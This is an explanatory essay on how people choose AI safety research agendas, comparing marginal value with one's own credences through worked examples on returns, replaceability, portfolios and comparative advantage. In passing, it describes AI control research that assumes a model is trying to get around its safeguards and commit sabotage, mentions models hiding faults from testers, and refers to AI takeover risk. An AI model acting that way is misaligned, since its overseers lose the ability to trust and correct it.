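# Choosing Work in AI Safety: Highest Marginal Value or One's Own Best Judgement

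## The two rules and when they conflict

People who choose their work for the good it will do often follow one of two rules, which can give opposite answers. One is to go where an extra person adds most, given what everybody else is doing. The other is to do the work that one believes is best. The rules can conflict wherever people share a broad aim but disagree about the means. The conflict is sharp in AI safety, the field that tries to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because many people enter it to do good and then find that its members disagree about what would help.

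A researcher who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning has two offers. One is from a large group in interpretability, the study of the computations inside an AI model. The other is from a small group in agent foundations, a branch of theory that tries to say precisely what it means for a system to have goals or make decisions. She thinks interpretability is more likely to make advanced AI safe, but many capable people already work on it, and she suspects its results would be much the same without her. The small group has open problems that nobody has worked on. She has to choose between the field she thinks is more likely to succeed and the one where her absence would matter more.

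### AI safety and its disagreements

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes technical AI safety as research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. The work includes measuring how dangerous a system is, building systems that behave as intended, monitoring and correcting them in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. A core part of this work is alignment, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines as the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case.

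AI safety researchers divide into research agendas, each with its own view of the problem and of what would solve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists dozens. The most ambitious kind of interpretability breaks a model into its working parts and checks what each part computes. Researchers in AI control work from the assumption that a model is actively trying to get around its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of it while catching any sabotage. Agent foundations supplies concepts and mathematics that a plan for aligning much stronger systems might need. The review lists far more recent output for interpretability than for agent foundations, which is a rough sign that more people work on interpretability.

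These agendas rest on different predictions about what will go wrong, and evidence is slow to show which predictions are right. A benchmark can show that a model solves hard problems, but a safety claim is a claim that something will not happen. Navaie points out that no finite set of tests can establish that for a system with practically unlimited inputs. Researchers also cannot ethically test a system until it fails if the failure could be a catastrophe for civilisation. Even when a model behaves well, it may only be hiding its faults from the testers. Researchers also seldom check one another's work. In a small pilot sample of alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim.

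People get equally weak feedback on whether their own careers are helping. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman, calls a project a "hidden failure" if it has users, citations and funding but does nothing for safety, or does harm, without the people running it noticing. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, admitting that his overall effect may turn out to be negative.

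Better feedback would not settle every dispute, because people have different views of what the danger is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) gives the example of research that stops chatbots from making things up. Someone worried about misinformation will want more of this research, but a person who fears that AI systems will seize control may think it does harm, because it also makes the systems more competent.

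Surveys and interviews show the same splits. In expert comments gathered for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several people doubted that current approaches to misaligned AI would be enough, while others thought the danger implausible because they believed AI has no goals of its own. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is based on interviews, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports a high level of expert agreement on research priorities, but experts can agree that many topics deserve work and still disagree about which one the next person should take up, which is what the researcher with two offers needs to know.

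### Credence, marginal value and the rules

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between zero and one. The researcher has a higher credence in interpretability succeeding than in agent foundations succeeding.

The marginal value of her joining an agenda is the difference that one more person makes, given what others already do. (The term also applies to one more unit of money.) To find it, she has to compare the world in which she joins with the world in which she does not. It is usually smaller than the average contribution of the people already there because returns diminish. The first arrivals take the best problems, and each additional person adds less than the one before. According to a comment on the post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a much smaller community of researchers would still have most of the current field's chance of averting disaster,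 so dividing that chance equally among the members overstates what a newcomer adds.

Under the marginal rule, she works where one more person would add most, taking others' choices as fixed. Under the own-credence rule, she works on whatever is best overall by her own credences, however many others are doing it. A further option, the portfolio approach, is to work out which division of people would be best for the group as a whole, then move the group towards it. Krakovna (2017) gave an early reason for such a division in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. If teams work under different assumptions, it is more likely that at least some of them are right.

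### Two questions inside one contrast

Nobody can look up a marginal value the way they can look up a job vacancy. To estimate what an extra person would add to agent foundations, somebody has to judge how likely the agenda is to work, how much good its success would do, and how much one person could change its chance of success. Those judgements are that person's credences. People often describe the choice as one between marginal value and their own judgement, which wrongly suggests that marginal values are public facts and one's own judgement is a private alternative to them.

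The familiar contrast conflates two questions. The first is whether a researcher should use her own credences or a pooled estimate that combines the views of many informed people, including hers. Adopting the pooled estimate in place of her own is a form of deference. The second is whether she should use those credences to rank work by its overall promise, meaning how likely it is to succeed and how much success would matter, or by the value of one more person doing it. She can combine either answer to the first question with either answer to the second.

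To compare what she should do under each combination, suppose she thinks agent foundations has a fair chance of succeeding, while her colleagues as a group think it has hardly any.

| | Rank by overall promise | Rank by the value of one more person |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own credences** | Interpretability. She thinks it likelier to succeed. This is the own-credence rule. | Agent foundations. She gives it a fair chance, and an extra person changes more there. |
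| **A pooled estimate** | Interpretability. Her colleagues prefer it even more strongly than she does. | Interpretability. The pool gives agent foundations so little chance that the open space there is worth little. |

The marginal rule gives her a different job in each cell of the right-hand column, so "go where you add most" is incomplete advice unless it specifies whose beliefs are used to estimate the value added. The bottom row depends on what we supposed about her colleagues. If they had rated agent foundations above interpretability but for some reason worked elsewhere, both cells in that row would have pointed to the small group. The row also depends on who counts as a colleague. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts at large and found that many did not know basic concepts of AI safety, so she could well get different answers from a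 pool of AI experts and a pool of safety researchers.

The familiar contrast leaves out the top right-hand cell, marginal value by one's own credences. This position is coherent, and people in the field recommend it and act on it. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* gives a recipe for it. ("Argmax" is mathematicians' shorthand for the option that scores highest, and AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) The reader writes down a credence for AGI arriving by each of several dates and the plan that would suit each date, then estimates how much each plan would lower the risk of catastrophe at the margin. The reader then follows the plan with the highest marginal effect, weighted by the credence in its date. One commenter made the good objection that a plan made as if the date were certain leaves out the value of learning more about the date, or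 about one's own usefulness if it turns out wrong.

The company AE Studio reasons similarly about whole agendas. *The Neglected Approaches Approach* presents the company's best guesses at alignment ideas that are both promising and neglected. Whether an idea is neglected depends on what other people choose to work on, but the judgement that it is promising is AE Studio's own. As a separate consideration, the company adds that it may not be the group best suited to pursue every idea on the list.

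*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a worked case of the pooled version of the marginal rule. Specialists rated how much solving each of a long list of research problems would reduce severe harm and, separately, whether a fixed sum of extra money would bring measurable progress on it. They rated some problems as highly important but unlikely to yield to a modest grant. One of these was understanding the mechanisms by which models reason, which is close to what the researcher's large group does. The survey multiplies the two scores and calls the product "promise". The name is confusing, because the second score makes the product a guide to the value of extra money, though a very rough one, since only a few people rated each problem.

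Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different choice, which possible future to prepare for. It separates how likely each arrival date for fully automated AI research is from how much an effort would achieve if that date proved correct, and warns against relying on either alone. It also concludes that, for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, researchers who can start now have the most effect if AI comes fairly soon, and funders if it comes somewhat later. The value of "one more person" therefore depends on who that person is and what they can contribute.

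Even careful writers confuse the two questions. *Doing good together*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "single-player" for the approach of choosing the best action at the margin while holding everyone else fixed. It later says that members of a community should ask which good opportunities the others most neglect, instead of which one seems best in general. But a single player who thinks at the margin already asks what others neglect. The question of which opportunity seems best in general belongs to the own-credence rule, so the guide's contrast there is between promise and marginal value, whether or not anyone is coordinating.

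### Where the rules agree and where they part

If everyone holds the same credences, pooling them changes nothing, so the two rows of the table are identical. The columns can still differ. If everyone in the field agreed and followed the own-credence rule, they would all work on a single agenda.

The two rules agree when crowding is not a factor. In an empty field, the agenda with the better odds is usually also the one where the first person adds most, unless the work needs a whole team before it can begin. They also agree under constant returns, where each newcomer adds as much as the last. Both cases assume that a person's effort goes about equally far on either agenda. A vital problem on which nobody can make progress has great promise but very little marginal value, however few people work on it.

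The columns give different answers only when crowding reduces the value of an extra person in interpretability enough to outweigh the researcher's initial preference for it. The marginal rule then sends her elsewhere. The rows can differ when she and the pool disagree, most of all about whether the work helps or harms. If she came to believe that interpretability mainly helped companies build dangerous systems faster, a shortage of people in it would give her no reason to join, though it might be an excellent reason by the pool's credences.

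The number of people already working in interpretability also affects both questions, in opposite directions. One more person adds less when there are already so many. But the crowding may mean that many informed people compared the options and judged this one best, which is a reason for her to be more confident in it. The strength of that reason depends on why they chose the field. O'Brien and colleagues warn that newcomers in particular risk drifting towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing ideas. If many people came that way, their number is only weak evidence that interpretability is the best option.

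All of this treats the other researchers' choices as fixed. 80,000 Hours considers that reasonable when other people won't react, as with donors who give out of emotional attachment and will keep giving whatever anyone else does. It is less reasonable when two research groups hire from the same small pool of graduates. If she turns down the interpretability post, somebody else will probably take it, perhaps the person who would otherwise have gone to agent foundations. In that case, her decision changes who works on each agenda but not how many people do.

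## How the value of one more person is worked out

The calculation is easiest if the researcher assumes that everyone else will stay where they are, whatever she does. This leaves out replaceability, the chance that somebody else would take the post she turns down, but she can correct the estimate for that afterwards.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

She cannot observe what one more person adds, but she can estimate it from parts that are easier to judge. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses three parts. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability (80,000 Hours prefers "solvability") is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem gets now, because one more person adds proportionally more to a small group than to a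 large one. The eleventh person on a problem adds 10% to the effort, and the ninety-first adds about 1%.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the factors with their units:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The middle units cancel, leaving a marginal value. The equation is true by definition, so it is useful only if the three parts are easier to judge than the whole. An estimate of what an extra person would achieve already accounts for neglectedness, so adding a bonus for it would count it twice.

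Ageing shows why scale, neglectedness and tractability all matter. According to 80,000 Hours, it causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think prevention would be very hard. That difficulty may cancel much of the advantage of working on such a large and neglected problem.

But tractability probably varies less than the other two factors. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and people seldom leave such a problem unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to solve a tenth of it. With a thousand times the resources, most solvable problems would get further than that. So it is a strong claim that one agenda is a thousand times less tractable than another,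 and it usually means that nobody has any idea how to begin.

### Ninety people and ten

Let interpretability be agenda A, with 90 people, and agent foundations agenda B, with 10. These numbers are invented. The researcher is sure that exactly one of the agendas will turn out to matter, and her credences are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Success is worth the same in either case. The value of the work on each agenda is her credence in it multiplied by the natural logarithm of its headcount:

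total value = 0.7 × ln(people in A) + 0.3 × ln(people in B)

The natural logarithm of the headcount rises by about 0.693 each time the headcount doubles. Doubling A is worth 0.7 × 0.693, or about 0.49, and doubling B is worth about 0.21. Doubling A is worth more than twice as much, but it takes 90 more people, while doubling B takes 10.

To get the value of one person, she needs the slope of the logarithm, which at a headcount of n is 1/n. The marginal value of joining an agenda is then her credence divided by its headcount. For A that is 0.7/90 = 0.0078, and for B it is 0.3/10 = 0.03. B wins by about 3.9 to 1, although she thinks A the more promising agenda. (The slope slightly flatters B, because one person is a big step for a group of ten. Adding a whole person to each formula gives 3.7 to 1.)

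Dividing each agenda's headcount by the total shows that its marginal value is proportional to her credence in it divided by its share of the people. B has 30% of her credence and 10% of the people, a ratio of 3. A has 70% of her credence and 90% of the people, a ratio of 0.78. With two agendas, credences and shares each add up to 100%, so if her credence in one exceeds its share of the people, her credence in the other must be below its share. She should therefore join B whenever her credence in it exceeds 10%, even if she is 89% sure that A is the agenda that matters.

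With three or more agendas, more than one can have a larger share of the credence than of the people. Joining any of these is better than joining an agenda picked at random in proportion to its current size, and the best one to join is the one with the highest ratio of credence to people.

By the same reasoning, moving one person from the agenda with the lower ratio to the one with the higher ratio raises the total until the ratios are equal. The total is highest when each agenda's share of people equals her credence in it, which means 70 people in A and 30 in B. If nobody already in the field will move, the first 29 newcomers should all go to B, and later ones should split about seven to three in favour of A.

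### Why returns might be logarithmic

All of this depends on the logarithm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, gives an argument for it that requires almost no knowledge of the problem. He assumes that work on a research question achieves nothing until the total effort passes some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. One way to represent that ignorance is to spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If the threshold lies between 10 and 10,000 person-years, the ranges from 10 to 100 and from 1,000 to 10,000 each get a third of the probability. Each doubling of effort then has the same chance of success, about 10%, and the chance that the next person-year succeeds is inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

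Past failure changes the figures slightly. After 100 person-years without success, we can rule out thresholds below 100, which raises the chance that the next person-year brings success from 0.14% to 0.22%.

The argument is different for a whole field, which contains many problems of very different difficulty. People tend to solve the easier ones first. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who noticed in the 1970s that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while their resources grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States have followed it too, though running out of easy targets may not be the whole explanation.

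The evidence is weaker for young fields such as AI safety. Cotton-Barratt expects returns early in a field to be better than logarithmic, and reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but behaviour closer to a square root in new ones. The study counted first-rate contributors, which is a doubtful measure of progress. If value grows with the square root of headcount, B's advantage drops to 1.3 to 1, and the researcher needs a credence above 25% in B to join it. Her credence of 30% is only slightly above that.

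### Other shapes of return

The table applies four assumptions to the same groups of 90 and 10 people and the same credences. The units differ from row to row, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Value grows with | One more person in A | One more person in B | Next person joins | Best split of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of headcount | 0.0078 | 0.03 | B, by 3.9 to 1 | 70 in A, 30 in B |
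| Square root of headcount | 0.037 | 0.047 | B, by 1.3 to 1 | 84 in A, 16 in B |
| Headcount (constant returns) | 0.7 | 0.3 | A, by 2.3 to 1 | Everyone in A |
| Square of headcount (increasing returns) | 126 | 6 | A, by 21 to 1 | Everyone in A |

When returns are constant, each extra worker achieves as much as the last. A problem's neglectedness then doesn't affect the value of adding one more person, so the two rules agree. Few research problems have constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard, though a commenter pointed out that only so many trucks fit in a backyard.

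Under increasing returns, each person who joins makes the next one more useful, so a crowd is a reason to join. But the crowd may have formed in the wrong place. If the researcher's credences were instead 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, one more person would still add more to A, because 90 people are already there. Yet all 100 working on B would achieve four times as much as all 100 working on A. People who decide one at a time, each by marginal value, would never all end up working on B. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are rare across whole problem areas, except perhaps at very small scale, and more common inside organisations. Agent foundations with ten people might be small enough to have increasing returns.

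A minimum team size makes the same difficulty worse. Suppose B produces nothing until it has 15 people, and follows the logarithm from then on. An eleventh person adds nothing to B, so the researcher joins A, where she adds 0.0078. Five people joining B together would add 0.3 × ln 15, or 0.81, whereas the same five would add only 0.04 to A. If her arrival raised the chance of B reaching 15 by even one percentage point, joining B would be worth slightly more than joining A. But if we hold everyone else's choices fixed, her arrival cannot raise that chance.

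People sometimes know enough about a problem to see such a threshold in advance. A comment on the backyard post uses a COVID vaccine as an example. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the logarithmic rule implied that the second million dollars would be as valuable as the second hundred billion. It wasn't, because a million dollars cannot deliver vaccines to billions of people. The commenter thinks people use the logarithm to express ignorance, and that anyone who knows how the problem is structured should drop it.

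Dividing credence by headcount also fails for an empty agenda. The result grows without limit as the headcount approaches zero, so the first person to take up any idea, however implausible, would seem to do unlimited good. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that every problem already gets at least a million dollars unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Some agendas are empty because nobody knows how to start on them. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have made them rich and famous, because they had no way to attack either problem.

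### Averages and margins

The post on the expected value of an AI safety career gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise turn out misaligned, and divided that chance equally among researchers. A commenter objected that this average overstates what a newcomer adds, and suggested assigning a fixed reduction in risk to each doubling of the field instead.

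Suppose that 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 would have had 8%. On average, each of the 1,000 adds 0.01 percentage points. If every doubling of the number of people adds two points, the next person adds only 0.003, less than a third of the average. The author's correction to the post uses a different curve, on which each person adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. On that curve, with the same two figures, the next person adds less than a fifth of the average.

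Another participant doubted that anyone could write down the true curve. One brilliant researcher might be a hundred times better than everybody else and still be unable to solve the problem alone, while a whole organisation could. That is a fair reason to distrust any exact figure, but it doesn't justify using the average, which is total value divided by headcount. The average equals the value of the next person only if value rises in a straight line from zero, and that is a stronger assumption than a logarithmic curve.

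Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure if work not done now could never be done later. Normally someone does it later, so an extra person brings the results forward. He also shows how to estimate marginal value from a field's history. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life per decade, then each 3% increase in spending buys about 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety has no comparable measure of output, so the researcher has to rely on judgement rather than a trend.

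Using headcounts also means assuming that people are interchangeable. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, and recommends adjusting the result for personal fit. B's advantage of 3.9 to 1 disappears if the researcher would be four times as productive in A as in B. She may well know more about her productivity in each than about how returns change as more people join.

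### Choosing a date to plan for

The same method can be applied to arrival dates for advanced AI instead of agendas. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, written in 2023, used the dates 2027, 2032 and 2042. It argued against newcomers' habit of deciding that AGI was close and dropping everything for work that might produce results quickly, before they had the skills to add much. A newcomer who could do far more good after a doctorate might do better to plan for a later date, even if they think an earlier one is more likely.

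Taken literally, the recipe counts each plan's value only in the future that suits it, which can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that AGI will arrive before he could finish a doctorate and a 0.4 probability that it will arrive afterwards. Starting work now would achieve 3 units of good in either case. A doctorate would achieve nothing if AGI came early and 5 units if it came late. The recipe gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for starting now and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for the doctorate, so it favours the doctorate. But starting now also achieves 3 units if AGI comes late, so its full expected value is 3.0. The post suggests choosing a plan that does good across several possible AGI dates, but only for people who are averse to risk. This newcomer should choose such a plan even if he is indifferent to risk.

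Several commenters objected that the numbers leave things out. One omission is the value of learning more, which a yearly review of the plan doesn't provide if nothing in those years produces new evidence. Trying research before committing to a doctorate, perhaps through an internship, would show whether he is any good at it. Another commenter tried to decide how long to explore by using a mathematical rule, which is to spend about 37% of the available time looking before settling. The result depended on when exploration had begun, and the commenter had no principled way to decide that. Starting from the present, with 15 years to go, the rule gave five or six years. Counting earlier work as a software engineer as exploration left about three, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one.

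According to another comment, marginal impact should not be confused with individual credit. A newcomer's best plan may be to join or build a team, or to write up why a project failed so that a hundred other groups can avoid repeating the failure, even though neither adds much to a personal record of discoveries. The calculation can still favor such plans, provided the newcomer counts everything that would go differently without him.

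Crowding also depends on the date. One commenter thought it more useful to be one researcher among 300 than among 1,500, and under logarithmic returns it is five times as useful. Forethought accepts that early dates are more neglected but weighs this against other factors, including the chance to build up money, people and understanding before the critical period. The date affects scale as well. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if fully automated AI research arrived around 2035 than if it arrived by the end of 2027, mainly because an early arrival carries more risk of a few people seizing power. By that estimate, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the later case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one.

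Forecasts have moved a lot since 2023, in both directions. The first of the recipe's three dates is now weeks away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates about four years later in a model released in December 2025. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new model accounted for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, and that its central date for an AI that can do nearly all software development on its own was May 2031.

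Within months the group's members were moving their forecasts the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave an earlier forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median, already earlier than the model's, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, superforecasters (the people with the best record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it more, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

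One of the 2023 comments had advised readers to allow for this, because people's forecast dates kept getting earlier. Todd's results support that advice, though anyone who had extended the trend would have been surprised in December 2025. For the newcomer, the size of the shift matters more than its direction. The doctorate is the better plan only if his credence in a late arrival is above 0.6. A revision of a few months would seldom move his credence across that threshold, but one of four years easily could.

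### Who counts as already working on it

Every version of the calculation needs a count of the people already working on the problem, and counting only those who call themselves AI safety researchers leaves out others whose work contributes. University scientists study related questions for their own reasons, and companies have to make AI products follow instructions before customers will trust them. 80,000 Hours calls such work indirect effort. It thinks that most progress against ageing, for example, has come from biomedical research with other aims.

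Suppose 200 academics do work relevant to agent foundations, and each contributes a tenth as much to the agenda as a dedicated researcher. B then has the equivalent of 30 people, and the marginal value of joining it falls from 0.03 to 0.01, which is still higher than A's if A has no outside help. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the ten dedicated people and lowers tractability instead, because doubling a group of ten increases the total work by a smaller proportion when outsiders do much of it. Done properly, this also gives 0.01. Making both adjustments would count the academics twice and give 0.0033, and the researcher would wrongly choose A.

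The discount for indirect work is mostly guesswork, but it can determine which agenda is the better choice. If academics' work loses only a tenth of its value because they are aiming at something else, B has the equivalent of 190 people and A is the better choice, but if it loses 98%, B has 14 and is better by a wide margin. Outside help changes the ranking only when one agenda gets proportionately more of it than the other. If outsiders double the effective headcount of both, B's advantage is still 3.9 to 1. Interpretability probably gets more help from companies than agent foundations does, because companies can use interpretability to find faults in their products, and this would strengthen the case for B.

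A low number of people working on a problem is encouraging only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good are likely to solve the problem anyway. A difference in values is the best reason to expect that good opportunities remain. If most people care little about future generations, someone who cares a great deal should find good opportunities that others have passed over. A difference in beliefs is less reassuring, since the people who stayed away may have been right.

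The estimate also has to apply to the years when the newcomer will be working. If B grew from 10 people to 50 while A stayed at 90, the value of joining B would drop to 0.006, below A's 0.0078. A newcomer who first spends five years on a doctorate has to guess how many people will be working on each agenda when she finishes, and many of those people have not yet chosen an agenda.

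## What changes when other people respond to your choice

If the researcher declines a group's offer, the group will try to hire somebody else. That person may leave another job to come, and a third person may then fill the job they left. So far she has assumed that everyone else stays where they are, so she needs to account for these moves before she compares her two offers.

### Who takes the job instead

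MacAskill (2014) makes the simplest correction in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie declined, the charity would hire somebody slightly less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week.

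In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct impact of a job was typically near zero. It took this back in 2015. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* includes an apology to anyone the argument had discouraged from taking a good job, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. Replaceability shows only that a contribution is smaller than it looks, and half of a large contribution is still large. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, or the next candidate may be much worse.

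The comparison with a replacement also leaves out what the replacement does next. Say Sophie takes the job and he goes to a second charity, where he saves six lives a week in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. Together they save sixteen lives a week, compared with nine if he had taken her job. Sophie's decision is therefore worth seven lives a week, even though he would have done her job almost as well. 80,000 Hours calculates this as the value of the opportunity, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of whatever the other person is now free to do. For Sophie, that is 10 − 9 + 6 = 7.

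The freed person may be replaceable too. The second charity might otherwise have hired a third doctor, who would have saved five lives a week and who now leaves charity work altogether. In that case, the freed person's move saves only one extra life a week there, and Sophie's decision is worth two lives a week. Todd (2012) called this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and argued for counting every step.

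The good a newcomer does depends largely on how the chain of displaced workers ends. If a field has more posts than suitable people, the chain ends when somebody fills a vacancy, and the newcomer has in effect added a whole worker. If it has more people than posts, the chain ends when somebody leaves the field. If all the posts were equally important, the people in the middle of the chain would do the same amount of good wherever they landed. The newcomer would then add her own output minus that of the person who left, plus whatever good that person does elsewhere.

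In practice, filling one job can disrupt other projects. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* describes a search for a researcher in which several candidates did not pursue the job because they thought they were replaceable. The job went to Rob Wiblin, who was probably better than any of them but had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague gave half his time to replacing him there, and the colleague's own project then had to look for a new director. Hiring one of the other candidates would have avoided both disruptions.

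For the researcher with two offers, the effect of her choice on headcounts depends on whether each group would find somebody else if she turned it down. The table uses the marginal values from the invented example, 0.0078 for interpretability and 0.03 for agent foundations. It assumes that any replacement is as good as she is and comes from outside AI safety. Each cell gives the better choice and how much better it is.

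| | Agent foundations would find someone else | Agent foundations would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability would find someone else** | No difference | Agent foundations, by 0.03 |
| **Interpretability would not** | Interpretability, by 0.0078 | Agent foundations, by 0.022 |

If she doesn't know whether someone else would fill each post, she can multiply its marginal value by the chance that it would otherwise stay empty. If that chance is 50% for interpretability and 10% for agent foundations, the products are 0.0039 and 0.003, and interpretability becomes the better choice despite being more crowded. She could estimate those chances better by asking each group what it would do if she said no. If the interpretability group would hire one of the ten people in agent foundations, the headcounts would be the same whichever post she took, so she should choose by comparing how well she and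 that person would do each job.

### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours thinks that single-player reasoning, which assumes your choice won't change what others do, goes wrong in communities whose members share an aim and watch what the others do. Its main example is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Suppose a research institute is short of $100,000. A donor who expects nobody else to give overestimates what a donation achieves, because others would probably have filled the gap. A donor who expects others to give may think a donation achieves nothing, but it would free the other donors' money for something else. If every donor waits for the others, the institute's leaders spend months raising money that several people were willing to give.

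The portfolio approach, as 80,000 Hours sets it out, has three steps:

1. List the opportunities that are good enough for the community as a whole to take up.
2. Work out the ideal allocation of people across them.
3. Ask what you can do to move the community towards that allocation over the coming years.

For the second step, 80,000 Hours suggests a rough split across problem areas, such as AI safety or global health. It would put 40% of people in the most effective area and 23% in the next one or two. Another 15% would spread out over neglected areas that might turn out to be top priorities, 12% would research which problems matter most, and 10% would work in areas with a high probability of success. These figures don't come from a formula, and 80,000 Hours says that any of them could easily move by ten points or more. It also says they assume every area can absorb about the same number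 of people. The split is for a community that agrees on its priorities, and people would spread out more if they disagreed.

Diminishing returns and the value of information each explain part of the spread. Someone who tries an unexplored area and reports back can redirect hundreds of others, whereas someone acting alone learns only for herself. 80,000 Hours guesses that a community should devote 5% to 30% of its resources to finding things out, which would mean 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000 dedicated members. It thinks the actual number is lower. Visible successes in areas that most people already value, such as global health, also improve the community's reputation.

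The portfolio approach and the marginal rule often lead to the same choice. In the invented example, the next person goes to agent foundations under both. The choices differ when several people have to move together, as in the case where agent foundations needs 15 people to produce anything. Under the marginal rule, an eleventh person never goes there, but someone using the portfolio approach would see that five more people should go and would start looking for the other four.

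She may not find them. 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile swaps won't happen, and that real communities fall somewhere between ignoring a member's choice and fully adjusting to it. If she joins the small group and the other four never come, she will have done worse than if she had followed the marginal rule.

### Comparative advantage

An ideal allocation also has to match people to jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* works through a case in which Carlie and Dave could each do research or outreach. The numbers are units of impact.

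| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Suppose Carlie would produce 7 units in outreach or 2 in research, and Dave would produce 4 in outreach or 1 in research. If outreach has room for both, both should do it, for a total of 11. But if each role has one place and a second person in either would add nothing, Dave should do research, even though he would achieve four times as much in outreach and Carlie is the better researcher. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research make 7 + 1 = 8, while the reverse makes 2 + 4 = 6. Dave has the comparative advantage in research because doing it instead of outreach lowers his output by 3 units, while it would lower Carlie's by 5. Advice to follow personal fit would mislead him. He is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach but only half as productive in research, so outreach looks like his better fit.

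The advice to Carlie reverses if Dave will do outreach whatever she does. She should then do research, where she would add 2 units, because she would add nothing by joining him in outreach. Their total would be 6. This assumes that Dave keeps the outreach place. If Carlie applied for it and the employer preferred her, outreach would produce 7 instead of 4, so she would add 3 units rather than the 2 she could add in research. Dave, without a job, might then take the research post after all and bring the total back to 8. An employer that picks the stronger candidate can produce the best arrangement even when the candidates ignore each other.

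According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage matters when three conditions hold:

- The roles have diminishing returns or depend on one another.
- Other people respond, at least partly, to what you do.
- The community's skills are a poor match for its needs.

Funding is the standard example of roles that depend on one another. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, with new figures for each. A Carlie produces 3 units by working directly on a problem or earns $4 to donate, a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2, and each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for all the Carlies to work, which produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 40 people to work, which produces only 60 units. So the Daves should be the funders, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much.

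A mismatch between skills and needs makes it more common for the best role for the group to differ from the one a person would choose alone, but this can also happen without a mismatch. 80,000 Hours notes that two people with identical abilities should still take different jobs if each job has only one place.

In AI safety, the condition most likely to fail is that people respond to one another's choices. 80,000 Hours points out that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore what the others choose. Two interpretability teams with similar views can agree which will build tools and which will run experiments. But a theorist in agent foundations who thinks interpretability is hopeless won't move into it just because the researcher has turned down a post there. The researcher can reasonably think about comparative advantage among colleagues who share her view of the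 problem, and treat most other people's choices as fixed.

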